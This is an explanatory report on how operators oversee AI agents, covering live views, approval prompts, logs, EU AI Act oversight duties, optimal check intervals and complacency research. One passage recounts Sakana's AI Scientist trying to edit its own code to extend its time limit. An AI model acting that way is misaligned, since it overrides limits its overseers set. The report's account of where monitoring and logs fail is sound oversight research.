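# Do operators watch AI agents in real time, or only review the logs afterwards?

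## What live monitoring of an AI agent is and what it is assumed to do

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, browsing the web or sending messages, over many steps. Its operator is the person responsible for it while it runs, who may be an engineer at a dashboard or a user who typed a request into a phone. Real-time monitoring means observing the agent during a run, early enough to change what happens. Post hoc review means examining the agent's outputs or its log (the stored record of the run) after the run ends. Companies sell agents, and the European Union regulates some of them, on the premise that a person can watch an agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Whether people do watch, and whether watching changes what they do, are empirical questions.

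### One run and what its operator can see

One example in OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a help page for paying customers, is asking ChatGPT to find an appointment at a US Department of Motor Vehicles and prepare the booking. The agent uses the cloud browser, a web browser on a remote computer, to read pages, click buttons and fill in forms.

By default, the agent asks for permission before it opens a new website. This request is an approval prompt, which stops the agent until the operator allows or refuses an action. If the site requires a login, the agent pauses again and displays a secure form, and the user can inspect the live website before typing a password. The user can then follow the agent's progress in the conversation. This is a live view, meaning any display of what a system is doing while it does it, from a scrolling list of actions to a control-room dashboard. A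 user who sees the agent going to the wrong office's calendar can stop the task or take over the browser. An interrupt is an operator's own decision to stop or redirect an agent mid-run. Another approval prompt should appear before the agent confirms the booking, and OpenAI advises users to check the final result.

The log that remains consists of the agent's messages, its tool calls (the commands it issues to a browser or other program) and their results. Engineers often call it a trace. ChatGPT agent, a product OpenAI has since withdrawn, kept the chat, the browsing history and the agent's screenshots in the user's history until the user deleted them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* help page.

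Nobody has to be present between the prompts, because the cloud browser keeps working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. An operator who has left depends on alerts, which are signals that reach the operator even when they have not chosen to look at a display. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), ChatGPT agent sent a phone notification when it had finished. By then the user could review the work but was too late to intervene.

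Approval prompts also depend on the agent recognising that it should ask. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for the product's launch, reported that the agent asked for confirmation in 91 percent of the test cases where it should have. OpenAI considered this an underestimate because of flaws in the test, and the rate was 99.9 or 100 percent for financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to document permissions. When the agent fails to ask, the user can catch the action beforehand only if they are watching.

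### Who the operators are

The person booking the appointment runs one agent on their own account. They know exactly what they wanted but may know very little about how the agent works. Software developers, by contrast, often oversee agents across several tasks and projects under time pressure. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and sorted their oversight into control set up in advance, joint planning with the agent, real-time monitoring and post hoc review.

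Staff who watch agents built into a company's own services see records of events rather than a chat. OpenAI's *Observability and usage*, a guide for developers, describes a stream of events that shows in real time what an agent is doing, a saved history of each session, and a dashboard with detailed traces. The stream consists of machine-readable entries, such as one recording that a turn has begun or ended. OpenAI's sample program for following the stream prints each entry and raises an error if the session fails or someone cancels a turn. If an agent booked the wrong appointment without a technical failure, the stream would still show a normal completion entry.

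The stored record can also have gaps. OpenAI's interface does not show whether the recorded output of a command is complete. For corporate customers of the old ChatGPT agent, the compliance logs contained the conversations but not the agent's individual actions on its virtual computer, so staff who relied on those logs might not have known what the agent clicked.

### From an available view to a changed outcome

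Live monitoring is supposed to prevent harm that post hoc review could only record. For it to do so, a whole chain has to hold:

1. A live view exists, and it shows the action that matters.
2. The operator opens it.
3. The operator looks at it while the action is on display.
4. The operator understands that something is wrong.
5. The operator intervenes.
6. The intervention comes in time to change the outcome.

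Each link depends on the ones above it, so losses compound. In an invented example, if each of the six links held 90% of the time when the earlier ones had held, the whole chain would hold about 53% of the time. If operators opened the view in only 20% of runs and nothing else changed, that figure would drop to about 12%. When so few runs are watched, a better display would help little unless it also led operators to open it more often.

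*The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, makes a similar argument. It holds that timely intervention depends on knowing what the system can and cannot do, observing its actions, and having control over its behaviour. In their experience, builders concentrate on intervention and sometimes control, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it. Passi and Singh similarly criticise many live views. A scrolling list of tool calls is easy to display, but it does little to help a user notice that the agent has retained false information from one of them.

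Psychologists have named two ways the third link can fail. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less often than its failures warrant, usually when other tasks compete for attention. Passi and Singh expect it to get worse as agents improve, because users have little reason to check a system that nearly always works. The vigilance decrement is the tendency to detect fewer rare events the longer one keeps watch, and it can affect even a person who has no other task and is trying hard. Freeing an operator from other duties ought to reduce complacency, but it could also make the watch longer and duller, which would not help with the vigilance decrement.

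Most evidence about monitoring bears on only some of the links. Researchers can use mathematical models to calculate how often a supervisor should look, but not whether anyone does. Laboratory experiments typically seat a participant in front of a display that is already open, so they begin at the third link. Many use a planted fault, which is a harmless error inserted on purpose to see whether the operator notices. They report a catch rate, the share of faults or dangerous actions that the operator notices and stops. A high catch rate in the laboratory doesn't show that anyone opens the display at work.

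Eye-movement recordings are closer to real working conditions. They show where a pilot looked, but not how the pilot interpreted it. Usage records from deployed agents count approvals and interrupts, but when a run has no interrupts, they don't show whether the user was satisfied with what they saw or wasn't watching. Interviews can provide evidence about the second link, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit. Accident investigators can sometimes trace the whole chain, but in cases that came to their attention because something went wrong. Measuring the effect of the whole chain would require giving some operators the live view, withholding it from others and comparing the outcomes. Even that comparison would not by itself show which link had failed.

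### The log that nobody reads

Operators may neither watch an agent live nor review its logs afterwards, though the question implies that they do one or the other. Reviewing a run afterwards can mean checking the output or reading the log. Reading the log is a much bigger job, and can take more time than the task was worth.

Passi and Singh give an example from a study of Magentic-One, a system in which five specialised agents work together. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to produce the two city names, and the raw record was 7,230 words long. Reading it would take about half an hour, so most people who doubted the answer would look it up instead.

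Checking only the output is sensible for a trivia question, but for other tasks it can miss what matters. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, a 2024 system for automating research, some experiments ran past the team's time limit. Passi and Singh recount that the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment run faster. The finished result may not show such an edit, so someone would have to look at the record of what the system did.

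An operator who reports reviewing an agent's work afterwards may have read the log carefully or only glanced at the last message. A lack of live monitoring would be more worrying if operators don't read the logs, because the same failure can recur until its effects become visible some other way. Operators who read the logs closely still miss the chance to stop the first failure, but they can prevent a second.

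### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bases legal duties on the premise. It has no separate category for agents, but its general rules for AI systems cover them, as the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains. The duties on logging and human oversight apply to an agent only if it counts as high-risk. The high-risk areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure and employment, so an agent that screens job applicants would probably qualify, while one that books an appointment for its user probably would not.

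*Article 12*, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. One purpose of these logs is to help deployers, the organisations that use the systems, monitor their operation. *Article 14*, in the same text, is mainly a design rule that requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Overseers must be able to "duly monitor" a system's operation, detect anomalies, override its output, and halt it with a stop button or something similar. The system must also be provided to the deployer in a form that helps overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

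*Article 26*, again in the European Commission's text, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to monitor the system in line with the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think that use of the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must report this and suspend use. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months.

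None of the three articles explicitly requires a person to be watching at any particular moment. A period of use can last for months, so a deployer whose staff read yesterday's logs while the system stays in service could plausibly claim to be monitoring it. Engineers also have room to interpret the duty. The appliedAI Institute's *Human Oversight*, a guide to engineering practice under the Act, gives dashboard warnings as an example of how to make a system monitorable, and a warning is more like an alert than continuous observation. Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification. It requires at least two competent people to check the system's output by separately verifying a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

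The duty to keep logs leaves a similar gap. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, most mid-sized companies have retention policies. But they often lack proof that the policies cover the AI systems in question and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

These duties do not apply yet. Legislators signed an amendment on 8 July 2026 that postponed them, and it took effect on 27 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, stand-alone systems in the listed high-risk areas have until 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law has until 2 August 2028.

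### Product promises and watch mode

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it told customers that "you're always in control". The announcement pointed to on-screen narration of the agent's work, permission requests before consequential actions, and the user's power to interrupt or take over at any point. This was a fair description of the controls. The entry on *ChatGPT Agent* in the AI Agent Index, an outside catalogue, also recorded a visible trace of the agent's activity and a way to stop it at any time. But the promise is about what users can do, and they have the same controls whether or not they are watching.

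For a time, OpenAI had a feature that addressed the difference. Operator, its browsing agent of January 2025, had a "watch mode" that required close supervision on particularly sensitive sites such as email and financial services, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*. ChatGPT agent inherited the feature. Once the agent was using its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the run. According to the system card, execution paused whenever the user became inactive or navigated away from the conversation. Watch mode thus enforced the second link in the chain and used activity as a rough stand-in for the third, but it could not establish that the user was following what the agent did. OpenAI added that it might revisit the arrangement as other safeguards developed.

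The products that had watch mode have since been withdrawn or reached their announced end date. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT agent. The agent in its Atlas browser paused on sites such as those of financial institutions "to ensure you're watching", according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*, but OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as the day Atlas would stop working. Among the replacements, the browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app lets the user follow the same page as the agent, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, and the cloud browser runs in the background.

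The help pages for both replacements describe permission requests, but neither mentions watch mode. This doesn't prove that OpenAI has dropped it, but a task that continues with the user's phone switched off does not depend on the user's constant presence. Users of the cloud browser can also let ChatGPT review new web addresses itself and ask them only when one seems unsafe. OpenAI still advises these users to stop the task if the agent opens the wrong site or uses incorrect information, which they can do only if they are watching.

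## Theory: how often a supervisor should look

A user who lets the cloud browser run for ten minutes before checking on it may have waited too long, but judging that requires a standard for how often to look. Engineers have worked on such standards since the 1950s, at first for pilots and plant operators who had more dials than they could watch at once.

### Dials and uncertainty

The psychologist John Senders published the best-known model in 1964. He treated a glance at a dial as a sample of a fluctuating signal and borrowed a theorem from communications engineering. Reconstructing a signal from regular samples requires at least two samples per cycle of its highest frequency, so if a needle's fastest swing back and forth takes ten seconds, the observer should look at least every five.

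*An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966), a report for NASA, restates the model and also covers how long each look should last. A look takes K log₂(A/E) + C seconds, where A is the typical size of the needle's swings, E is the reading error the observer can tolerate, K is the time needed per bit of information, and C is a fixed time for moving and settling the eyes. Multiplying the length of a look by the number of looks per second gives the share of the observer's time that the dial takes up. A dial that needs a half-second look every five seconds takes up 10%, so one person could not keep up with eleven of them.

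Senders and colleagues point out that most real observers only want to know whether a value is still within acceptable limits, not to reconstruct the signal. An observer like this should look again once the probability that the value has left those limits passes a threshold, which depends on the effort of looking and the harm of missing a deviation. Two people watching the same dial can therefore reasonably check it at different rates.

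In an earlier experiment with four signals, observers looked at each signal about as often as the theory predicted. But the signals were equally strong and the deviations that mattered were equally large, so how often observers looked had to depend on how fast each signal changed. Senders and colleagues also limited their theory to operators near overload. They thought the underloaded case was harder to analyse and often less important in practice. Someone watching a single AI agent work through a list of web pages is probably much closer to being underloaded.

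In 1970 the engineer Thomas Sheridan asked how long a supervisor should wait between looks to get the best overall payoff. He assumed that the supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information available. In his model, the supervisor estimates in advance how much a look is likely to improve the next decision and weighs that against the cost of looking. *Supervisory sampling and control* reports an experiment in which participants predicted a randomly fluctuating signal and paid both for each sample and for their errors. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways.

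### A missed failure is not proof of complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki used this theory in 2000 to criticise research on complacency. Someone watching several displays will miss some events even with the best strategy, because they cannot look everywhere at once. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and then show that they looked less often. In 2003 Moray distinguished complacent operators, who look too seldom, from sceptical ones, who look too often, and called those who get it right "eutectic". *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that apparent complacency "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

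In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) worked out such a standard for a flight simulation used in many complacency experiments. Participants steer an aircraft, manage its fuel and watch four engine gauges that an automated system normally corrects. If the automation fails to correct a gauge, they have ten seconds to notice. Bagheri and Jamieson measured how performance on each task varied with the rate of looking, then found the combination of rates with the lowest total penalty. The best strategy was to look at the gauges about every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

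These figures barely changed when the automation corrected 87.5% of malfunctions instead of 56.25%, because Bagheri and Jamieson defined the penalty for missed automation failures as the share a participant missed. Missing one of two was therefore as bad as missing half of a much larger number. Catching a given share of ten-second failures takes the same rate of looking however rare they are, so by this measure an operator should watch a reliable system about as closely as an unreliable one.

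Bagheri and Jamieson applied the standard to eye movements from 24 participants. The group with consistently reliable automation looked at the gauges too little, but came closer to the best strategy as the sessions went on, whereas complacency should grow with experience of a reliable system. The group's detection scores stayed poor throughout, so a researcher with only those scores would have missed the improvement.

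### The best interval between checks

For most operators of AI agents, the number of failures matters more than the share they catch. Suppose an operator checks an agent every T minutes and each check costs c. Checking then costs c/T per minute. The agent fails at random, λ times per minute on average, and each failure does d of harm per minute until the operator notices. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes. The total cost per minute is

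c/T + λdT/2

A longer interval saves on checking but lets failures run for longer. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λd/2, equals zero, which gives

T = √(2c/λd)

At this interval the operator loses exactly as much to checking as to unnoticed failures.

In an invented example, a check takes half a minute (c = 0.5), the agent fails once every 200 minutes (λ = 1/200), and each minute of unnoticed failure wastes a minute of the operator's time (d = 1). The best interval between checks is √200, or about 14 minutes. For an agent ten times as reliable, it is √2000, or about 45 minutes, which is only about three times as long.

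| Time between checks | Cost per hour, one failure per 200 minutes | Cost per hour, one failure per 2,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 6.1 minutes |
| 14 minutes | 4.2 minutes | 2.4 minutes |
| 45 minutes | 7.4 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

The operator doesn't need to know the failure rate precisely. An operator who underestimates it by a factor of four will wait twice as long between checks as they should, which raises the total cost by only 25%.

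*Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a robotic car that is right so often that its driver relaxes, though its remaining errors can still cause a crash. An operator who followed the square-root rule would avoid this danger. If an agent became ten times as reliable, unnoticed failures would do more harm than before only if the operator stretched the interval more than tenfold, from 14 minutes to over 140, or stopped looking altogether.

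The rule assumes that the agent fails at a constant rate, that the harm builds up steadily and stops as soon as the operator notices, and that every check reveals any failure that has occurred. The last assumption is optimistic. If each check had only a 50% chance of revealing a failure, failures would go unnoticed for an average of 1.5T minutes instead of T/2, and the best interval in the example would fall from 14 minutes to about 8. Operators who find an agent's log hard to follow should look more often if they can't get a better display.

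The rule also assumes that the agent keeps running indefinitely. A user who will inspect the finished result anyway only has to decide whether to look before then. In a run of L minutes, one look at the halfway point reduces the expected harm from λdL²/2 to λdL²/4. With the figures above, this reduction exceeds the half-minute spent looking only if the run lasts more than 20 minutes, or about 63 minutes for the more reliable agent. Many agent turns are much shorter, so a user who only reviews the results may be doing the right thing.

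### Actions that take seconds

That conclusion fails when an agent can do all of the damage at once. If an agent deletes a customer database in five seconds, an operator who glances at the display every 14 minutes has about a 0.6% chance of looking during the deletion, and would still have to understand it and react in time. If each such failure does a fixed harm D, the cost per minute is c/T + λD. The harm no longer depends on T, so more frequent checks only raise the total.

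The operator has to check before the action, which is the purpose of an approval prompt. If the proposed action is wrong with probability q, the operator would refuse a wrong action with probability s, and a wrong action would lose D hours of work, the prompt is worthwhile when qsD is greater than the time it takes to answer. Suppose answering takes half a minute and a wrong deletion would lose ten hours of work. If the operator always spots a wrong deletion, the prompt saves time on average when more than one proposed deletion in 1,200 is wrong. If the operator approves nine out of ten wrong deletions, that threshold rises to one in 120.

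### Several agents at once

Researchers who study robot supervision call the number of robots one person can manage the fan-out. They calculate it by dividing the time a robot can work unattended by the time it needs from the operator, then adding one. If an AI agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 12/3 + 1 = 5. While the operator deals with one agent, the other four keep working.

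This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agents need attention one at a time and that the operator does nothing else. In practice, two agents will sometimes need help at the same moment. Senders and colleagues had already described the same problem for people monitoring dials. They treated the observer's attention as a single channel, so one source of information may have to wait while the observer deals with another, and the observer may miss what happens in the meantime.

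Fan-out can also look much too high if one counts only the time spent checking. An agent that needs a half-minute check every 14 minutes has a fan-out of 29. But if each of those 29 agents failed once every 200 minutes, the operator would face a failure about every seven minutes. If each failure took ten minutes to repair, the operator would fall steadily behind.

### Scheduling checks within a task

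*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) applies the same trade-off to AI agents, but counts steps instead of minutes. The researchers first watched eight people use commercial agents for five tasks, such as booking a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the tasks, participants checked the work only at the end. Seven of the eight were dissatisfied with this, but checking every step didn't appeal either, and one participant said of it, "I'd rather do it myself".

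Participants usually started by comparing the final screenshot with what they had wanted. If it was wrong, they skimmed the history, then went through it from the beginning until they found the first bad step. They told the agent how to fix that step and waited while the agent redid the rest. The most common error was a mismatch between the agent's list of actions and its screenshots. In one case the list recorded a click on July 4th but the screenshot showed July 9th, so a user who read only the list would have missed the mistake.

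Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a model. They assumed that outputs are clearly right or wrong, that users must review from the last point they verified, and that one error spoils every later step. How much extra work a late check creates depends on where the first error is. If an agent goes wrong at step 3 of 10 and the user checks only at the end, the user inspects three steps and the agent redoes eight. With a checkpoint after step 5, the user still inspects three steps, but the agent redoes only three.

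Nobody knows in advance where an error will occur, so the model weights each possible location by its probability. If the user last verified step i, the probability that the first error comes at step m is the probability that every step in between succeeds, multiplied by the probability that step m fails. An algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, where the user always checks. For each possible starting point, it picks the next checkpoint that minimizes the expected time for the rest of the task.

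The researchers tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community, using simulated agents for shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. With the scheduled checkpoints, participants averaged 229 seconds per task, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they confirmed only at the end. The checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. These figures come only from paired runs that contained an error, although each participant also did one run without an error. Extra confirmations can only add time to an error-free run, so the average saving would be smaller with a more reliable agent.

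Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checkpoints. The experiment compared them only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that the algorithm places checkpoints better than even spacing would. The model also accounts only for time. Zhou and colleagues recommend mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

Participants sometimes misjudged when to check. Many thought the shopping task trivial and expected to need few confirmations, although the agent often failed at it. In both studies, people with nothing to do while the agent worked turned to other tasks.

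## Laboratory experiments on people watching automated systems

In the first famous experiments on monitoring, participants had no other task. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why airborne radar operators missed submarines, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a similarly monotonous test.

### Mackworth's clock

Each participant sat alone and watched a blank clock face with a single pointer. The pointer moved one step every second, and a full circle took 100 steps. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer moved two steps at once, and the participant had to press a key. The session lasted two hours without a break.

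Mackworth reported in 1948 that participants caught about 84% of the double steps in the first half hour, 74% in the second and 72% in the last. Most of this vigilance decrement therefore appeared within the first hour. Participants also took longer to respond as the watch went on. Shorter watches, breaks and feedback on performance helped, as did amphetamines in the short term.

These percentages probably don't carry over to someone watching an AI agent. A double step was over almost at once, so a brief lapse was enough to miss it, whereas an agent that opens the wrong calendar may stay there for half a minute. But Mackworth's participants had no machine to rely on if they missed a double step, while an operator supervising a mostly reliable system knows that things will usually go well even if no one is looking.

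### Three tasks at once

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) studied people who had to watch an automated system and do other work as well. Its main experiment used the flight simulation that Bagheri and Jamieson later adopted for their study of optimal monitoring. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, had already described the method in detail.

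The participants were 24 adults aged 19 to 43. They steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by switching pumps on and off while the automation monitored the four gauges. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a pointer shifted away from the middle of its gauge. If the automation detected the shift, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the failure from the pointer's position alone and press the right key.

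For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block (87.5%) for half of this group and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For a second group, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the automation stopped working altogether in the last 20 minutes of the final one.

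The researchers expected the first group to do worse. They drew on psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly see something in the same form settle on a view of it early and stop questioning it. A system that behaves the same way in every block should encourage people to do this, even if it is often wrong.

As predicted, participants whose automation alternated in reliability caught more of its failures (82%) than those whose automation had constant reliability (33%). The gap became substantial after about 20 minutes. When the automation broke down completely, the constant-reliability group improved but still did worse than the other group.

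Within that group, participants whose automation failed seven times per block did no better than those whose automation failed twice, which Parasuraman and colleagues found somewhat surprising. Frequent failures apparently did not keep people alert if the failure rate stayed the same.

If the 33% catch rate applied equally to both halves of the constant-reliability group, about 29 of every 100 malfunctions got past both the computer and the participant at the lower reliability, compared with 8 at the higher. With alternating reliability, only about 5 did. The alternating system caught only 72% of malfunctions on average, fewer than the better constant system, but its users caught enough of the rest to more than make up the difference.

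The two groups did about equally well at steering and managing fuel, so the alternating group did not catch more failures by neglecting its other work. The researchers told both groups to focus on steering and fuel, but also to supervise the automation because it was not completely reliable. The instruction to focus elsewhere may explain some of the low catch rate, but it cannot explain the difference between the groups. The researchers inferred complacency from missed failures alone, an inference Moray later criticised.

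The Navy report describes another experiment, in which the computer took over one of the three tasks completely for ten minutes at a time. Participants could not intervene in the automated task. The researchers asked them to note any odd behaviour by the automation and report it afterwards, but did not question them after every block, to avoid encouraging them to search for it. Participants reported half or fewer of the deviations in each task: 50% in steering, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. The differences between tasks mean little because only six people were assigned to each automated task.

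### The effect disappears when there is nothing else to do

In a second experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave 16 people only the gauges to watch. These participants detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. The gauges were evidently easy enough to read. People had missed failures earlier because of the combination of constant reliability and other tasks that needed their hands.

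This seems to conflict with Mackworth's results, since Mackworth's participants also had only one thing to watch. The number of events was similar, as Mackworth's pointer made 12 double steps per half hour and the automation in the gauge experiment failed between 6 and 21 times. But a gauge stayed wrong for ten seconds, so participants could look away for several seconds without missing a failure. The gauge sessions also lasted 30 minutes rather than two hours, and the gauge's pointer jumped back to the centre after a correct response, so participants knew immediately that they had been right.

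Telling an operator to stop doing other things might therefore help a lot over half an hour, but it would also remove much of the reason for automating the task. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tried a compromise in which they handed the gauges back to the participant for a while and then automated them again. They scheduled the handover in advance for some participants and made it depend on poor monitoring for others. Both arrangements improved monitoring. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be the user doing an occasional task by hand, although the experiment doesn't show how often that would be necessary over weeks of use.

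### One failure in a long run of successes

A system that misses one malfunction in eight is far less reliable than most people would tolerate at work. Experimenters use such systems partly because rare failures take so long to study. At 16 malfunctions every ten minutes, automation that caught 99.9% of them would fail about once every ten hours. With realistic reliability, an experimenter can collect only one or two observations from each participant, so estimates of how often people notice failures are imprecise. If 10 of 20 people notice a single failure, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 73%.

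Robert Molloy and Parasuraman ran an experiment in 1996 with one automation failure in a half-hour session. Participants with several tasks were more likely to miss the failure near the end of the session than near the beginning. Complacency and the vigilance decrement can therefore occur together, and having other tasks does not keep an operator alert to the automated one.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, extended the test over three sessions. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays for failures, including a single failure of the automation. Realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring, and as reliability rose, they trusted the system more and monitored it less well. They also monitored less well as they gained experience with the system, and when the monitoring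 was more mentally demanding.

These findings differ from earlier ones in two ways. Parasuraman and colleagues had found no effect of reliability itself, but they compared 56.25% with 87.5%, and people may treat both as unreliable. The effect of experience is harder to reconcile. Bagheri and Jamieson's eye-movement recordings suggested that, over successive sessions, people with consistently reliable automation came closer to the best rate of looking, while Bailey and Scerbo's participants monitored less effectively as time went on. Bagheri and Jamieson's automation never exceeded 87.5% reliability, so its users still met failures every few minutes and could learn from them. A user whose agent hasn't made a visible mistake in a month is more like Bailey and Scerbo's participants.

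Overall results can improve even when monitoring gets worse. Suppose engineers raise a system's reliability from 87.5% to 98%, and its operator stops watching. Failures now go uncorrected in 2% of cases. To match that with the old system, the operator would have to catch 84% of its failures, which is more than even the attentive group managed in 1993. Complacency is more dangerous when the remaining failures are much more harmful than those the engineers removed, or when the whole system breaks down and the operator has to take over.

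### Training and expertise

Most participants in this research were students or other people with no flying experience. But in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They reached a similar conclusion about automation bias, in which people follow an aid's bad advice or fail to act when the aid gives no warning. In their account, neither training nor instructions prevent this bias, and teams are susceptible too.

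In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers a decision aid that warned them when two aircraft were on course to come too close. When the aid worked, it improved their performance and reduced their workload. But when it failed to warn of a conflict, controllers were less likely to detect that conflict than when they worked without the aid.

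The researchers also recorded eye movements. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less often with the aid than without it. Unlike the gauge experiments of 1993, this study linked a missed failure to a measured drop in looking. The controllers knew how to find conflicts themselves, and did so more reliably without the aid.

Letting trainees see the automation fail is more promising than telling them that it might. Even one failure can sharply reduce people's trust in a system. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated process-control system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that participants who had experienced failures during training checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures were possible. It is less clear how long this caution lasts. If people monitor a reliable system less as they gain experience with it, as Bailey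 and Scerbo found, the benefit of one early failure may wear off.

### The pattern across experiments

Researchers pooled 18 experiments from 1990 onwards and found a trade-off they called the "lumberjack effect", after the saying about trees that the higher they are, the farther they fall. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A system that only highlights information counts as less automated than one that recommends an action, which is less automated than one that carries the action out.

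The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. More automation was associated with better performance while the system worked (+0.51, from 16 experiments) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34, from nine). It was also associated with poorer awareness of what was happening (−0.29, from 11), although four of the 11 experiments found no effect and two found the reverse.

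The trade-off looked much steeper in experiments where the automation ranged from helping a person understand a situation to choosing what to do about it. AI agents go well beyond helping a person understand. The correlation between automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, but this appears to come from only two experiments, both by overlapping groups of researchers in Berlin. The number of tasks made no obvious difference. That doesn't contradict the 1993 result, because the outcome here was how well people took over a task, and someone can notice a breakdown promptly and still be out of practice.

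The method was also coarse because it used only the order of the conditions and whether the differences were statistically significant, so a moderate effect in a small experiment counted as zero. Metzger and Parasuraman's study scored zero on every measure, even though the controllers were worse at detecting the conflict that the aid missed.

In a reply to the researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning object more broadly, doubting that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform with a reasonably complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from a task with four gauges and a joystick may not apply to a control room. They would rather study complex settings directly and derive design principles from the findings.

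Research on partly automated cars gives some support to this caution. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025), a meta-analysis, describes the earlier literature as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, but others did not. Findings also differed on whether the automation changed drivers' mental workload.

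### Looking without seeing

Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers missed a conflict after looking at the radar less. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, people can also miss important and conspicuous information about an automated task even when they look at it, because their attention is elsewhere. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness.

In 2013, Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for small nodules. They had inserted a picture of a gorilla, many times the size of a nodule, into one set. Twenty radiologists did not report seeing it, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of them had looked straight at it. Radiologists are not looking for gorillas, so the study probably overstates how often experts overlook something that belongs to their task. It does show that looking directly at something is weak evidence of having noticed it.

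A study of display layout suggests that something similar may happen with automation. In the original gauge experiments, the gauges were at the edge of the screen, so participants could have missed failures because they rarely looked there. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre and tested 12 people. Participants whose automation had constant reliability still monitored poorly, and those whose automation had variable reliability still did well, so moving the gauges did not solve the problem. The researchers did not establish where participants were looking.

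Manzey and colleagues studied more deliberate checking in a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check each diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. When the aid eventually got one wrong, some participants followed it without checking. Others opened all the readings they needed to see that it was wrong, but still followed it. They may have expected the readings to confirm the diagnosis and glanced at them without working out what they implied.

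In the chain from an available view to a changed outcome, these participants completed the second and third links but failed at the fourth. Features that check for a user's presence, as OpenAI's watch mode did, would not have detected this failure. A better test would be a question that the operator can answer only by understanding the display, such as which date the agent has selected, though it would add another interruption.

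### Inside and outside the laboratory

The strength of these experiments is that researchers controlled the conditions. They could change how consistently the automation worked, or take away the other tasks, and attribute the change in catch rates to what they had done. Researchers can rarely do this with records of ordinary use, because people who watch a system closely may differ in many ways from those who don't, and may be watching because they already expect trouble.

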